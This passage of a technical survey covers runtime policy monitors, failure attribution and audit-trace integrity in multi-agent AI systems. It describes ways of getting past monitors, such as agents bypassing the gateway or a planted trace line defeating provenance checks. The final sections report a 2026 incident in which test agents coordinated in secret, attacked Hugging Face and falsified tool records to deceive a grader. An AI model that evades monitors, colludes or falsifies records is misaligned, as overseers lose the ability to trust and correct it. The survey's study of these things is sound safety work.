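Some rules can be enforced during a run, but only by a monitor that covers several agents. For example, a company might let each of three payment agents spend up to €5,000 a day, with a combined daily limit of €10,000. If each agent pays €4,000 in a day, each stays within its own limit, but the total of €12,000 exceeds the combined limit.

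| Payment | Agent's own total | Verdict on its €5,000 limit | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A pays €4,000 | €4,000 | Allow | €4,000 |
| Agent B pays €4,000 | €4,000 | Allow | €8,000 |
| Agent C pays €4,000 | €4,000 | Allow | €12,000 |

Each of the three checks gave the right verdict on its own rule and every agent obeyed, but the company still overspent by €2,000. The combined limit is a safety property because the breach occurs at a definite step, the third payment. However, the three separate monitors can together guarantee only that the total stays within €15,000.

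A joined trace would reveal the breach if it included the payment amounts, but these are tool arguments, which are often not stored. If the agents ran in separate traces, an auditor would need another way to connect them, such as the bank account or a correlation ID (AWS's term for an identifier that the application itself passes along even when a new trace begins). Either way, the discovery would probably come too late, because tracing software normally exports a span only after the operation has finished, and by then the bank would have accepted the third payment.

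To stop the payment, the company needs a ledger that checks the total and reserves the money in one indivisible step. Agents A and B would reserve €4,000 each, and the ledger would reject agent C's payment because only €2,000 remained. Showing every agent the running total isn't enough, because all three could check it at the same moment, see that nothing had been spent, and conclude that their payments were within the limit. The company could instead give each agent a fixed third of the limit, which needs no shared ledger. But each share would be €3,333, too little for any of the three payments, even though the full limit has room for two.

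Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested these remedies on a team of three agents that shared an allowance of 20 command runs.

| Arrangement | Runs of the task that exceeded the allowance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team shown the live total | 4 of 5 |
| Central count that refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed quotas of 14 and 6 | 0 of 5 |

These results come from five runs per arrangement, on one task with one model. The zeros are unsurprising, since a count that blocks the 21st command can't be exceeded. The result for the live total is more informative because the agents could see the exact figure and still exceeded the limit, although the live total reduced the median number of commands from 70 to 29.

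In an earlier version of the experiment, the guard made no difference because it counted internal ledger entries, which the task already limited, while the teams issued between 22 and 67 shell commands. A trace of those runs could show checks that ran, passed and were obeyed, even though they counted the wrong thing. An auditor should compare what a check counted with what the rule limits.

Spending on the models themselves is harder to cap. *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that a model call's token count is available only after the call finishes, so usage may already have passed a threshold by the time a monitor halts the program. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets, describes the usual remedy of reserving a cautious estimate before each call. It also points out that a model provider's cap can't cover a budget spread over several providers.

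### How well run-time checkers work

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) summarizes four of the systems that check agents' actions against written rules while the agents run. AgentSpec has a small language for writing rules, Progent limits which tools an agent may call, GuardAgent has a second agent write code to do the checking, and ShieldAgent converts policy documents into rules with probabilities. Each came with its own benchmark, so their published success rates are hard to compare.

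FORGE is the most relevant to the invoice run because it follows influence across agents. It keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, and before each action it evaluates the rules against everything that may have influenced that action. The dispute rule could look like this, in simplified form:

```
Deny(p) :- Payment(p, inv), Upstream(r, p),
           ReportsDispute(r, inv), not Settled(inv).
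```

The monitor refuses payment *p* if *p* may descend from an earlier report *r* that records an unsettled dispute over the same invoice. It could stop the payment of invoice 17 even though the coordinator's message never mentioned the dispute. The monitor would need access to the payment service's calls, and some program would have to convert the checking agent's sentence into the fact `ReportsDispute`.

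In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs through a monitor with five general rules, each requiring an approval before a risky kind of action, such as a payment or a deletion. The recordings came from AgentDojo and STAC, a set of attacks built from tool calls that each look harmless. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) used 50 harmless tasks and five models to measure how often its own checker wrongly stopped a task.

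| Test | Attacks | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE, rule about the source of each action's details (AgentDojo) | Success fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | Completion fell from 83.7% to 62.5% |
| FORGE, ban on consequential actions after reading untrusted text (AgentDojo) | Success fell from 14.1% to 0.6% | Completion fell from 83.7% to 33.2% |
| Kekatos and colleagues, AgentDojo recordings | Flagged 70.1% of successful attacks | Flagged 29.3% |
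| The same, banking tasks only | Flagged 97.4% | Flagged 79.2% |
| The same, STAC recordings | Flagged 71.8% | None in the set |
| *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* | Success fell by a factor of 4.5 | Stopped 1.6% |

In the two FORGE rows, the stricter rule, a ban, prevented slightly more attacks, but agents completed about half as many ordinary tasks under it.

The missing-record problem explains the high rate of false alarms in the recordings. AgentDojo's traces contain no approval events, so the monitor treated every risky action as unapproved. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword search for risky tools would have given the same result. Better records help only if attackers can't write to them. When the monitor also used the trace to check where a payee or recipient came from, one planted line defeated a simple version of the check in 94–99% of the runs that the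 check would otherwise have flagged. The attack stopped working when the check tied each detail to the lookup that produced it.

The checker wrongly flagged four of the 250 harmless runs, or 1.6%. All four contained cautious wording, such as a plan to verify the user's permission, which the checker mistook for a safety problem. This low error rate doesn't show how well the checker would do on real payments, where legitimate and harmful actions look much more alike.

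Checks can also help agents finish their work. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although one model did slightly worse on the airline tasks. A refused agent receives an explanation and can try again. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also reports that its checks raised success by blocking changes that would have made the task impossible to complete. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, however, found no significant effect from its checks on τ²-bench. The benefit probably depends on how often the agent breaks a rule that the check covers.

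Checks based on fixed rules add little delay. FORGE's median decision on τ²-bench took less than a millisecond. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) found that its check added less than 2.5% to a model request of about 1.67 seconds. *AgentWall* (2026) averaged 0.198 milliseconds in a small test by its developers, though it refused one deletion that it should have referred to the user. In practice, most of the delay comes from blocked agents trying again.

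Even when the rules are right, FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the monitor's facts are accurate. An agent that opens its own network connection can bypass the monitor. *ActPlane* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks did not test such indirect routes, for example when an agent starts another program to carry out a forbidden action. ActPlane enforces its rules in the operating system instead.

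The facts can also change between the check and the action. In one of Heng's experiments, a figure the agent had read changed before it acted. Ordinary policy checks let the outdated action through in 10 of 10 episodes, whereas a system that checked the figure again let through none. The record of a check should therefore include which version of the facts the check used. Refusing every action whose data have changed would block harmless actions, since many changes make no difference to the action. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) measures how often this happens.

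### Tests with several agents

Tests of policy checks across several agents are still few and small. Palumbo and colleagues compare FORGE with six earlier systems and report that none tracks dependencies between agents. Their own multi-agent test used MALADE, in which five agents look for links between drugs and health problems. Under the policy, an agent could query the FDA's database only after a supervisor approved it and only on behalf of a user with the right role.

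The agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. FORGE increased the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, mainly because blocked agents asked for approval and tried again.

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, studied breaches that occur because agents know different facts. In their example, a research agent writes an internal note about a bug fix in "Titan", a secret project. A marketing agent that doesn't know the name is secret puts the news in an email to customers, so a breach occurs even though both agents follow the rules they know.

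Their system attaches a signed token to each message, listing the restrictions that apply to its sources. A program running alongside the receiving agent can send the source's department a yes-or-no question before anything goes out. The token is tied to the source rather than the wording, so summarizing the message can't remove it. In the invoice run, a token on the checking agent's report could have carried the restriction past the coordinator's message. If the token applied to the whole report, though, it might also have held back the nineteen valid payments. The method fails if the restriction exists only in somebody's head or in a document that nobody has converted into data.

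Wu and Gong tested it on 200 invented scenarios, of which 160 were breaches and 40 were safe. Its F1 score, which combines the share of breaches found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.95, and each check took 106 milliseconds. A filter based on prompts scored 0.85. But a program that raised an alarm in every scenario would find all the breaches and be right 80% of the time:

F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 + 1) ≈ 0.89

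The filter did worse than flagging every case would have, and the new system did only modestly better than that. The benchmark has too few safe cases to show how often the system would interrupt ordinary work.

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) also tests multi-agent systems. It turns regulations into rules that a program can run, then puts agents under pressure from urgency or a superior's orders. It measures whether the agents comply, but not whether a checker stops them when they don't.

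### Checking at the gateway or judging the whole run

Checking at the tool gateway is most justified for payments. The gateway can refuse a transfer before the money moves, apply the same rule to every agent regardless of supplier, and keep the agents' combined spending within a limit, which no single agent can do. It also records each decision where the action happens. But someone has to write the rule in advance, in terms a program can evaluate, and every wrong refusal delays legitimate work.

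A reviewer who judges a whole run afterwards can interpret free text, compare runs and apply a rule that nobody had thought of at the time. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) built a benchmark of about 60,000 cases for this kind of judgment, which it illustrates with a shopping agent whose purchases together exceed a set budget. A false alarm at this stage takes up some of a reviewer's time but doesn't delay a supplier's payment. For this reason, Kekatos and colleagues consider a false-alarm rate of 29.3% suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking actions.

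Reviewing only the results of runs isn't enough to tell whether an agent followed policy. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) relabelled runs from τ³-bench for policy violations, because the existing labels mostly cover whether the agent completed its task. Under the new labels, 123 of one model's 164 runs broke at least one policy.

Language models can read long runs cheaply, but *VIGIL* (2026) argues that a model acting as judge applies no fixed definition of a breach and can't reliably identify the step where one occurred. A manager who wants to recover the money for invoice 17 needs to know which step that was.

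If a rule makes clear what counts as a breach, a company can use the same check before an action or afterwards, on the trace. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a checker that gives the same verdict either way, because the verdict depends only on the call and the stored facts. The company could test a new dispute rule on last month's traces, count the valid payments it would have refused, and let it block payments only once that number is acceptable. The test is useful only if the traces include the facts the rule needs. If they omit the manager's decisions, the check will count every payment she approved after a dispute as a breach.

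## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Once the company knows that the payment of invoice 17 broke the manager's condition, an engineer has to decide what to repair. The coordinator left the dispute out of its message, and the payment agent paid without asking. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and step that caused a failed run. This is hard because the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out.

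### The decisive error

The usual definition comes from Who&When, a benchmark that appeared in 2025. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a successful one. Everything before that step stays as it was, and everything after it follows from the corrected version. In symbols, let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that would have resulted if the agent at step *t* had acted correctly. The decisive error is then

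*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which step *t* was wrong and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ succeeds

The "responsible agent" is the one that acted at *t*\*. In the invoice run, three steps are worth testing.

| Step | Was it wrong? | Would correcting it have prevented the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking agent reports the dispute | No | Nothing to correct |
| Coordinator's message omits the dispute | Yes | Very probably |
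| Payment agent starts paying without asking | Arguably | Yes, if the coordinator had answered accurately |

The decisive error is the coordinator's message. A decisive error has to be a wrong step, because changing many harmless steps could also have changed the outcome. For example, invoice 17 would have stayed unpaid if the checking agent had rejected the whole batch, but the agent's accurate report was not a mistake.

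### Where the definition strains

The wrong payment required both the coordinator's omission and the payment agent's failure to ask. Under the definition, the coordinator is the cause only because it acted first. If two errors are each enough to make the run fail, no agent meets the definition. Suppose the checking agent had also approved invoice 9, which charged for goods that never arrived. Correcting the coordinator's message would have prevented the error on invoice 17, but the run would still have paid invoice 9, so no single correction would have made the run succeed. An auditor can get around this by treating the two payments as separate failures.

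Assigning a failure to one agent is also difficult when a later agent should have caught the error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent explicitly assigned to check facts misses it, the paper attributes the failure to the checker. If the payment agent's standing instructions told it to confirm that no invoice was in dispute, this rule would attribute the failure to the payment agent, while the Who&When definition would still select the coordinator. For the same trace, a program that answers "coordinator" could therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

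The definition also assumes that a corrected run has one outcome. Since agents vary from run to run, it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. It makes more sense to ask how much a correction raises the chance of success:

effect of step *t* = *P*(success with step *t* corrected) − *P*(success with step *t* as recorded)

Someone then has to decide how large an effect must be before the step counts as decisive.

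Human experts often disagree as well. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experienced engineers marked every step they judged to have helped cause the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, all three marked 16.2%, and only one marked 56.1%. They disagreed partly because they expected different strategies. An engineer who thinks an agent should have searched the web first will find fault with different steps than one who would have accepted writing code first.

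These figures probably overstate disagreement about the decisive error, because the engineers could mark as many minor faults as they liked. Chen and colleagues asked their experts to name one component and one step per run. Before discussion, agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This agreement is reasonable, but it leaves some doubt about the labels used to score any automated method.

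### Three ways to read a log

Who&When contains 184 failed runs, and human experts labelled each with one responsible agent and one decisive step. Some runs come from teams of agents that a program assembled, and these average about 9 steps. The others come from systems that people designed, and average about 29 steps. The benchmark came with three methods of using a language model to find the error.

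- *All at once* gives the model the entire log and asks for the agent and the step.
- *Step by step* shows the model one more step at a time and asks whether the error has just occurred. It stops at the first yes.
- *Binary search* asks which half of the log contains the error, then divides that half again until one step remains.

A log of 128 steps needs one question with the first method, up to 128 with the second and seven with the third. Each method could go wrong on the invoice run. Given the whole log, the model has to find one short message in a long text. Going step by step, it may stop at a step that looks odd but is harmless, because it can't see what happens later. Binary search may narrow the log to a part that contains the coordinator's message but not the checking agent's report, and without the report the message looks normal.

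The headline accuracy figures in 2025 were 53.5% for identifying the agent that caused a failure and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. Identifying the agent is easier because there are few agents to choose from, and a wrongly chosen step may still belong to the right agent.

### Results in 2026

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the 2025 methods with newer models and compared them with its own. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on all 184 runs with the model GLM-5.2.

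| Method | Agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 68.5 |
| Step by step | 46.7 | 27.2 | 60.9 |
| Binary search | 54.9 | 31.5 | 60.9 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 71.7 |

DeFA's 52.7% is a large improvement on 14.2%. Better models account for part of it, since binary search reached 37.5% with Qwen3.8-Max. DeFA's advantage is small in the last column. An engineer who reads three steps either side of the suggested one would find the error almost as often with the simplest method as with DeFA. With a third model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the simplest method did slightly better on this measure, at 72.8% against DeFA's 69.0%.

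Long runs remain a serious problem. DeFA found the exact step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps but in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps, though it still did better than the other methods on the longer runs.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested leading commercial models with plain prompting. The best scores for finding the exact step were 52.4% on the short runs, from GPT-5.6 Terra, and 39.3% on the long runs, from Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the agent, scoring 66.7% on the short runs and 82.1% on the long ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long runs. One long run would then change a score by 3.6 percentage points, so small differences between these models mean little.

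They also found that the internal activations of small open models contain more information about the failing step than the models' answers do. A simple classifier trained on the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the step in 47.6% of the short runs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14.3% with the same model. However, the classifier was trained on labelled examples and may partly have learned where in a run this benchmark's errors tend to occur.

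Scores are much higher on *Who&When Pro* (2026), a successor to Who&When with 12,326 failed runs. On a selection of its text runs, DeFA named the agent in 85.4% of cases and the exact step in 80.3%. Even when it was simply given the whole log, the model found the step 69.7% of the time. The main reason is probably that researchers inserted the errors in Who&When Pro, whereas those in Who&When occurred naturally. An inserted error may stand out more from the steps around it.

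Some of the inserted errors could also be found without analyzing the failure. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) found in *BLADE* that in 636 of 811 runs from one system, the inserted step was the only event that differed from the system's own progress ledger, so a method could score well just by comparing events with the ledger. They removed the ledger before testing, and the all-at-once method still found the step in 78.7% of these runs. The ledger therefore can't explain most of the high scores, but anyone reporting a result on this benchmark should state which fields the method could read.

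TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, contains traces in which people have marked and classified the errors. Later benchmarks include *LongRCA Bench* (2026), for long runs, and *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), for agents that do research. Who&When is still a more useful measure of progress since 2025 than these, because researchers keep testing new methods on the same 184 runs.

### Missing inputs and single answers

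Low scores come partly from incomplete logs, as well as from weak readers. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from such a log. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs with complete records, then hid parts of the records and measured the effect.

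| What the method could read | Agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the agents and the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The test used models from the generation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Newer models would probably score higher, but the drop is the more lasting result. Without inputs, an auditor of the invoice run would see a report from the checking agent and a message from the coordinator, but no proof that the coordinator received the report. A standard trace with default settings leaves out the outputs as well.

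In and colleagues blame the benchmarks for another reason. A failure can have several reasonable explanations, and a benchmark with one accepted answer marks the others wrong. The researchers asked models for several answers, combined these into a ranking of steps, and compared the ranking with the experts' votes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the runs of hand-designed systems and 0.79 on the others, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. Combining models from different companies produced higher scores.

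The models clearly find steps that experts also consider faulty, but the claim that earlier low scores came from the benchmarks rather than the models is overstated. A good ranking is useful for debugging, but a model can produce one by listing plausible faults without settling which one changed the outcome. Single-answer labels alone are also unlikely to explain DeFA's poor result on long runs, because it did much better on short runs labelled the same way.

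### Following an error through the run

DeFA's gains come from drawing a graph of the run before looking for the decisive error. It first connects each step to the earlier ones it relied on, such as a tool result to its call or a calculation to the number it used. It then builds a second graph of suspicious steps, tracing where each error came from and whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected it. A model chooses the decisive error from the steps in this second graph.

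In one Who&When run, a browsing agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, an assistant used it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the system gave a wrong count at step 19. The table was correct and had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the assistant left that film out and counted the one below it instead. Following the links from step 19 back to steps 16 and 12 showed that the assistant introduced the error at step 16.

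When Deng and colleagues removed the links between errors but kept the same candidate steps, exact-step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The candidates included the correct step in only 83.2% of runs, so choosing among them could not give a higher accuracy than that.

A link shows that one step used another's output, but not whether it used that output correctly. BLADE therefore examines selected handoffs and labels whether the receiver used the source faithfully, introduced an error, passed on an existing error or repaired one. Adding these labels raised exact-step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points over links alone.

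In the invoice run, the coordinator's message would count as a new error because the report it drew on was correct. The payment agent is harder to label because it could be passing on the coordinator's error, but BLADE also counts accepting a claim without verifying it as a new error. The disagreement over who should have caught the omission therefore also arises when choosing the label.

BLADE's findings that a step introduced an error are also weaker evidence in natural failures than in inserted ones. A step with such a finding was the decisive one 59.5% of the time in one system's runs with inserted errors, but only 11.9% of the time in the natural failures of Who&When. Steps without such a finding were decisive 5.2% of the time in Who&When. An auditor who acted on each of these findings in natural failures would be wrong most of the time.

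In both methods, a language model infers the links from the text. Guo and colleagues describe their links as plausible relations, not verified causes. To test whether a step caused the failure, somebody has to change that step and see what happens.

### Changing one step and running again

In a counterfactual replay, the tester restores the system to its state just before a suspected step, changes that step and lets the agents continue. For the invoice run, the tester would use a simulated bank. Because the agents vary, each version has to run many times. These invented results show what the test could reveal:

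| Change | Runs, out of 20, that left invoice 17 unpaid |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Coordinator writes "do not pay 17 until the manager decides" | 19 |
| Coordinator writes "there is an open query on 17" | 8 |
| Payment agent first asks whether any invoice is in dispute | 18 |

The first correction raises the chance of avoiding the payment from 5% to 95%, an effect of 0.90. The size of the effect depends on the replacement sentence. The vaguer one has an effect of only 0.35, so a tester who tried it alone might conclude that the coordinator's message mattered much less than it did. The last row has an effect of 0.85, so the payment agent's failure to ask was also a cause. Replay can show that both agents contributed to the failure, but not which one to blame. Testers decide that by applying the rule that the earliest error counts.

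Chen and colleagues tested a program that read the trace, proposed candidate steps, reran the system from those points and used the results to revise its answer. Exact-step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. These gains are small for the extra work. One likely reason is that replay can't help if the true step is not among the candidates found by reading the trace.

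According to Deng and colleagues, FAMAS runs the same task many times and uses the variation between runs to estimate which actions are suspicious, while REFLECT and CausalFlow change individual steps between runs. *AgenTracer* uses replay and deliberately inserted faults to label a large set of failed runs, then trains a small model on them. The trained model only has to read a log, so most of the computation happens during training. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%, though both are now old models.

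Inserting a fault also produces a label that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. To build *Who&When Pro*, researchers replayed the first part of a successful run exactly, inserted an error and let the run continue. They kept a run only if the error turned success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark. This makes the label much more reliable than an expert's judgment, because the original run succeeded without the error. The method also excludes the hardest cases. Every run in the benchmark has one known error that caused the failure, whereas the invoice run had two agents that could each have prevented the payment.

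### What a trace must contain for a replay

TraceElephant keeps the records and software needed to restart its runs. A standard trace omits most of what TraceElephant stores unless the operator requests it.

| Needed | In the invoice run | In a standard trace |
|---|---|---|
| Full input to each model call | Checking agent's report, coordinator's message | Opt-in |
| Each agent's instructions and tools | Whether the payment agent had to check for disputes | Opt-in |
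| Tool arguments and results | Invoice contents, replies from the bank | Part of the payload, often not stored |
| Exact version of each model | The models behind the coordinator and payment agent | Usually a model name |
| Code and settings of the system | Permitted handoffs, limits on text length | No |
| State of outside systems at that step | Unpaid invoices, shared notes, account balance | No |

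Seyedghorban and colleagues record message previews and hashes, which do not allow a replay because nobody can rebuild the coordinator's input from a hash.

Stored tool results are enough to replay a run only up to the changed step. If the payment agent now asks about disputes, it may send a query that wasn't in the original run, so the trace would have no reply to it. The tester then needs a working copy of the outside system to generate the reply, because repeating the step against the real bank could pay the supplier again.

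The payment agent also belongs to another company. Without that company's cooperation, the auditor can replay the coordinator's part of the run but has to guess how the payment agent would have responded. The payment agent's provider may also have replaced the model since the failure. A replay on the new version shows how the current agent behaves, which helps with repairs but is weaker evidence of what happened in October.

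### Causing a failure and answering for it

In this research, "responsible agent" means the agent that acted at the decisive step. Chen and colleagues say they want to help developers repair systems. Accountability means having to explain the loss and compensate for it. The coordinator can do neither, so those duties fall on people and organizations.

Finding the agent and step that caused a failure may not identify the person who should answer for it. Suppose an engineer had set the coordinator's program to cut every report at 500 characters, and the report mentioned the dispute after that point. The coordinator would still have written the message that led to the payment, but it would have left out the dispute because it never received that part of the report. The engineer's decision doesn't appear in any step of the run, so a method that has to choose a step can't select it.

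Or suppose the payment company had agreed to confirm disputed invoices before paying. It might owe the company an explanation, and perhaps the money, even if twenty replays showed that the coordinator's message was the decisive error. The finance manager may have to answer for granting a general permission to pay, although she took no part in the run after her first request. To divide the loss between them, someone has to examine the contract, each party's duties and what each could reasonably have foreseen. The trace helps with the last of these, mostly by showing what information was available and when.

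Assigning blame also requires stronger proof than debugging does. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that rewrites an agent's instructions after failures. Accuracy on new spreadsheet tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's own diagnoses. So a method that misses the exact step in nearly half of the Who&When runs can still be useful to a developer, who can test a change and undo it if it doesn't help. A supplier or employee who is blamed because of a wrong diagnosis can't undo the result in the same way.

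Automated attribution is therefore best used to decide what a person should read first, and it is cheap enough for that. Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE cost about $1.90 in model use for all 1,228 of their failed runs, while the engineers who labelled runs for In and colleagues needed about 31 minutes for each of the longer runs. Before anyone sends the payment company a claim for invoice 17, a person should compare the checking agent's report, the coordinator's message and the payment agent's instructions with what the two companies agreed.

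## Whether the record is complete and true

Anyone who compares the checking agent's report, the coordinator's message and the payment agent's instructions assumes that no other message mattered and that the stored text is genuine. The first assumption is about coverage, the share of relevant activity that the record contains. The second is about integrity, which means that the record matches what happened and has not been altered since.

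A trace can be incomplete even when every span in it is accurate. Suppose it lacks a second message, in which the coordinator wrongly told the payment agent that the dispute was settled. An auditor would conclude that the payment agent had no reason to think it could pay invoice 17. A trace can also be false even though it contains every message and every call. For example, the stored reply from the bank might read "held for approval" when the bank had in fact sent the money.

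Auditors need different tests for missing entries and false ones. They can't find a missing message by studying the remaining ones more closely, and a complete list of entries isn't evidence that each entry is true.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The public account of the investigation is unusually detailed. Investigators tried to establish what a large group of agents had done, working from records that were incomplete and partly false.

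Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

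Wijk and colleagues worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The message board had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and each transcript contained one agent's actions and recorded reasoning. The messages were hard to understand on their own, and a transcript did not show who had acted on the messages its agent sent. The investigators therefore matched messages to the agents that had written and read them, which let them follow a project from one agent to the next.

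OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August, and used the records to look for why agents had turned to the board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198.

### Assignments without handoffs

One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. These made up about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received work that originated with this agent. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

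Handoff spans would not have recorded these links. OpenAI trains its models to work with subagents through an official collaboration tool, but these agents had separate tasks and had found their own channel. An overseer who relied on handoff spans would have seen isolated runs and could easily have concluded that the agents were working alone.

The assignments were not delegations in the strict sense either, because nobody had given the coordinator any authority to pass on. Agents may have taken its messages for instructions anyway. One researcher told the investigators that training in collaboration could explain this, but the investigators did not look into it.

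The links are also less certain than parent links in a trace, because there were no identifiers to follow. AI classifiers decided which messages counted as assignments, and the 10% figure compares counts from two different ways of making that decision.

### How much the transcripts contained

Coverage is easy to define:

coverage = relevant activity in the record / all relevant activity

The share of activity that was recorded is hard to calculate because unrecorded activity doesn't appear in any count, which leaves the total unknown. An investigator needs a second list of activity from another source, and here the message board provided one. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from those sent between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one.

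| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found only the agent | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

(Their finer breakdown lists seven messages in the middle group, which would bring the total to 101.) They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. Finding 93 in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share between about 86% and 97%.

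Much of the missing activity had an ordinary explanation. Three of the sampled messages were sent after the agent's transcript broke off. Two came from an agent whose working environment had been reset, which removed its recent work from the transcript and from its own context. The agent later reasoned about finding messages it did not remember sending. A separate calculation put the activity lost to resets at 3–4%, which fits the message search.

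The estimate covers only messages on one board, not what agents did in their own environments without writing about it. OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for mentions of that board, so an agent that used only other channels would be missing from both records. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same internal service, which the investigators found plausible but did not check carefully. Both teams found agents exchanging files elsewhere.

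Even so, the test showed that an earlier set of transcripts was incomplete. During their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found the writers of six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them to their writers. Allowing for writers that the search had missed, the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then provided the larger set.

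The smaller set had also misled Wijk and colleagues. A name that kept appearing in the messages looked like a phase of some joint project. Only the fuller set showed them that it was usually the name of the coordinating agent, so low coverage had kept them from recognizing the most important participant.

### Putting the times back

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover these with the time and computing power available. Without them, the investigators could not have placed the agents' actions on a common timeline.

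They rebuilt the times from moments when an agent had learned the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date. Between two such moments, they assumed that every step took equally long. If steps *a* and *b* have known times, the estimate for a step *k* between them is

*t*ₖ = *t*ₐ + (*k* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*) × (*t*_b − *t*ₐ)

For example, if step 40 happened at 14:00 and step 60 at 14:10, step 50 gets the time 14:05. But if step 41 was a search that ran for nine minutes, step 50 really happened after 14:09.

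To test the method, the investigators removed known times one by one and estimated them from their neighbours. In about 139,000 such trials, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the trials mostly covered places where estimating was easy. Estimates near the start or end of a transcript may be off by hours. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes.

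The method is accurate enough to follow an attack that unfolded over days, but it can't show which of two agents acted first when their actions were a minute apart. It also placed one event before the board existed, which the investigators believe is a mistake. With the times that ordinary spans record, they could have avoided most of this work.

### Transcripts that were partly false

About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of tool calls. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. They found no agent using falsification to hide a larger plan, but they can't rule it out, because better falsifications would be harder to find and their search missed some cases they knew about from other evidence.

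The investigators could often tell from the agents' recorded reasoning that a result was false, an advantage that future investigators may lack. The agents tried to deceive an automated grader that they believed would read their actions, but they made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, and the investigators aren't sure why.

OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with the investigators'. OpenAI states that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The investigators found false results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different log, but neither team explains whether they do. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing their own, so they could not ask about it.

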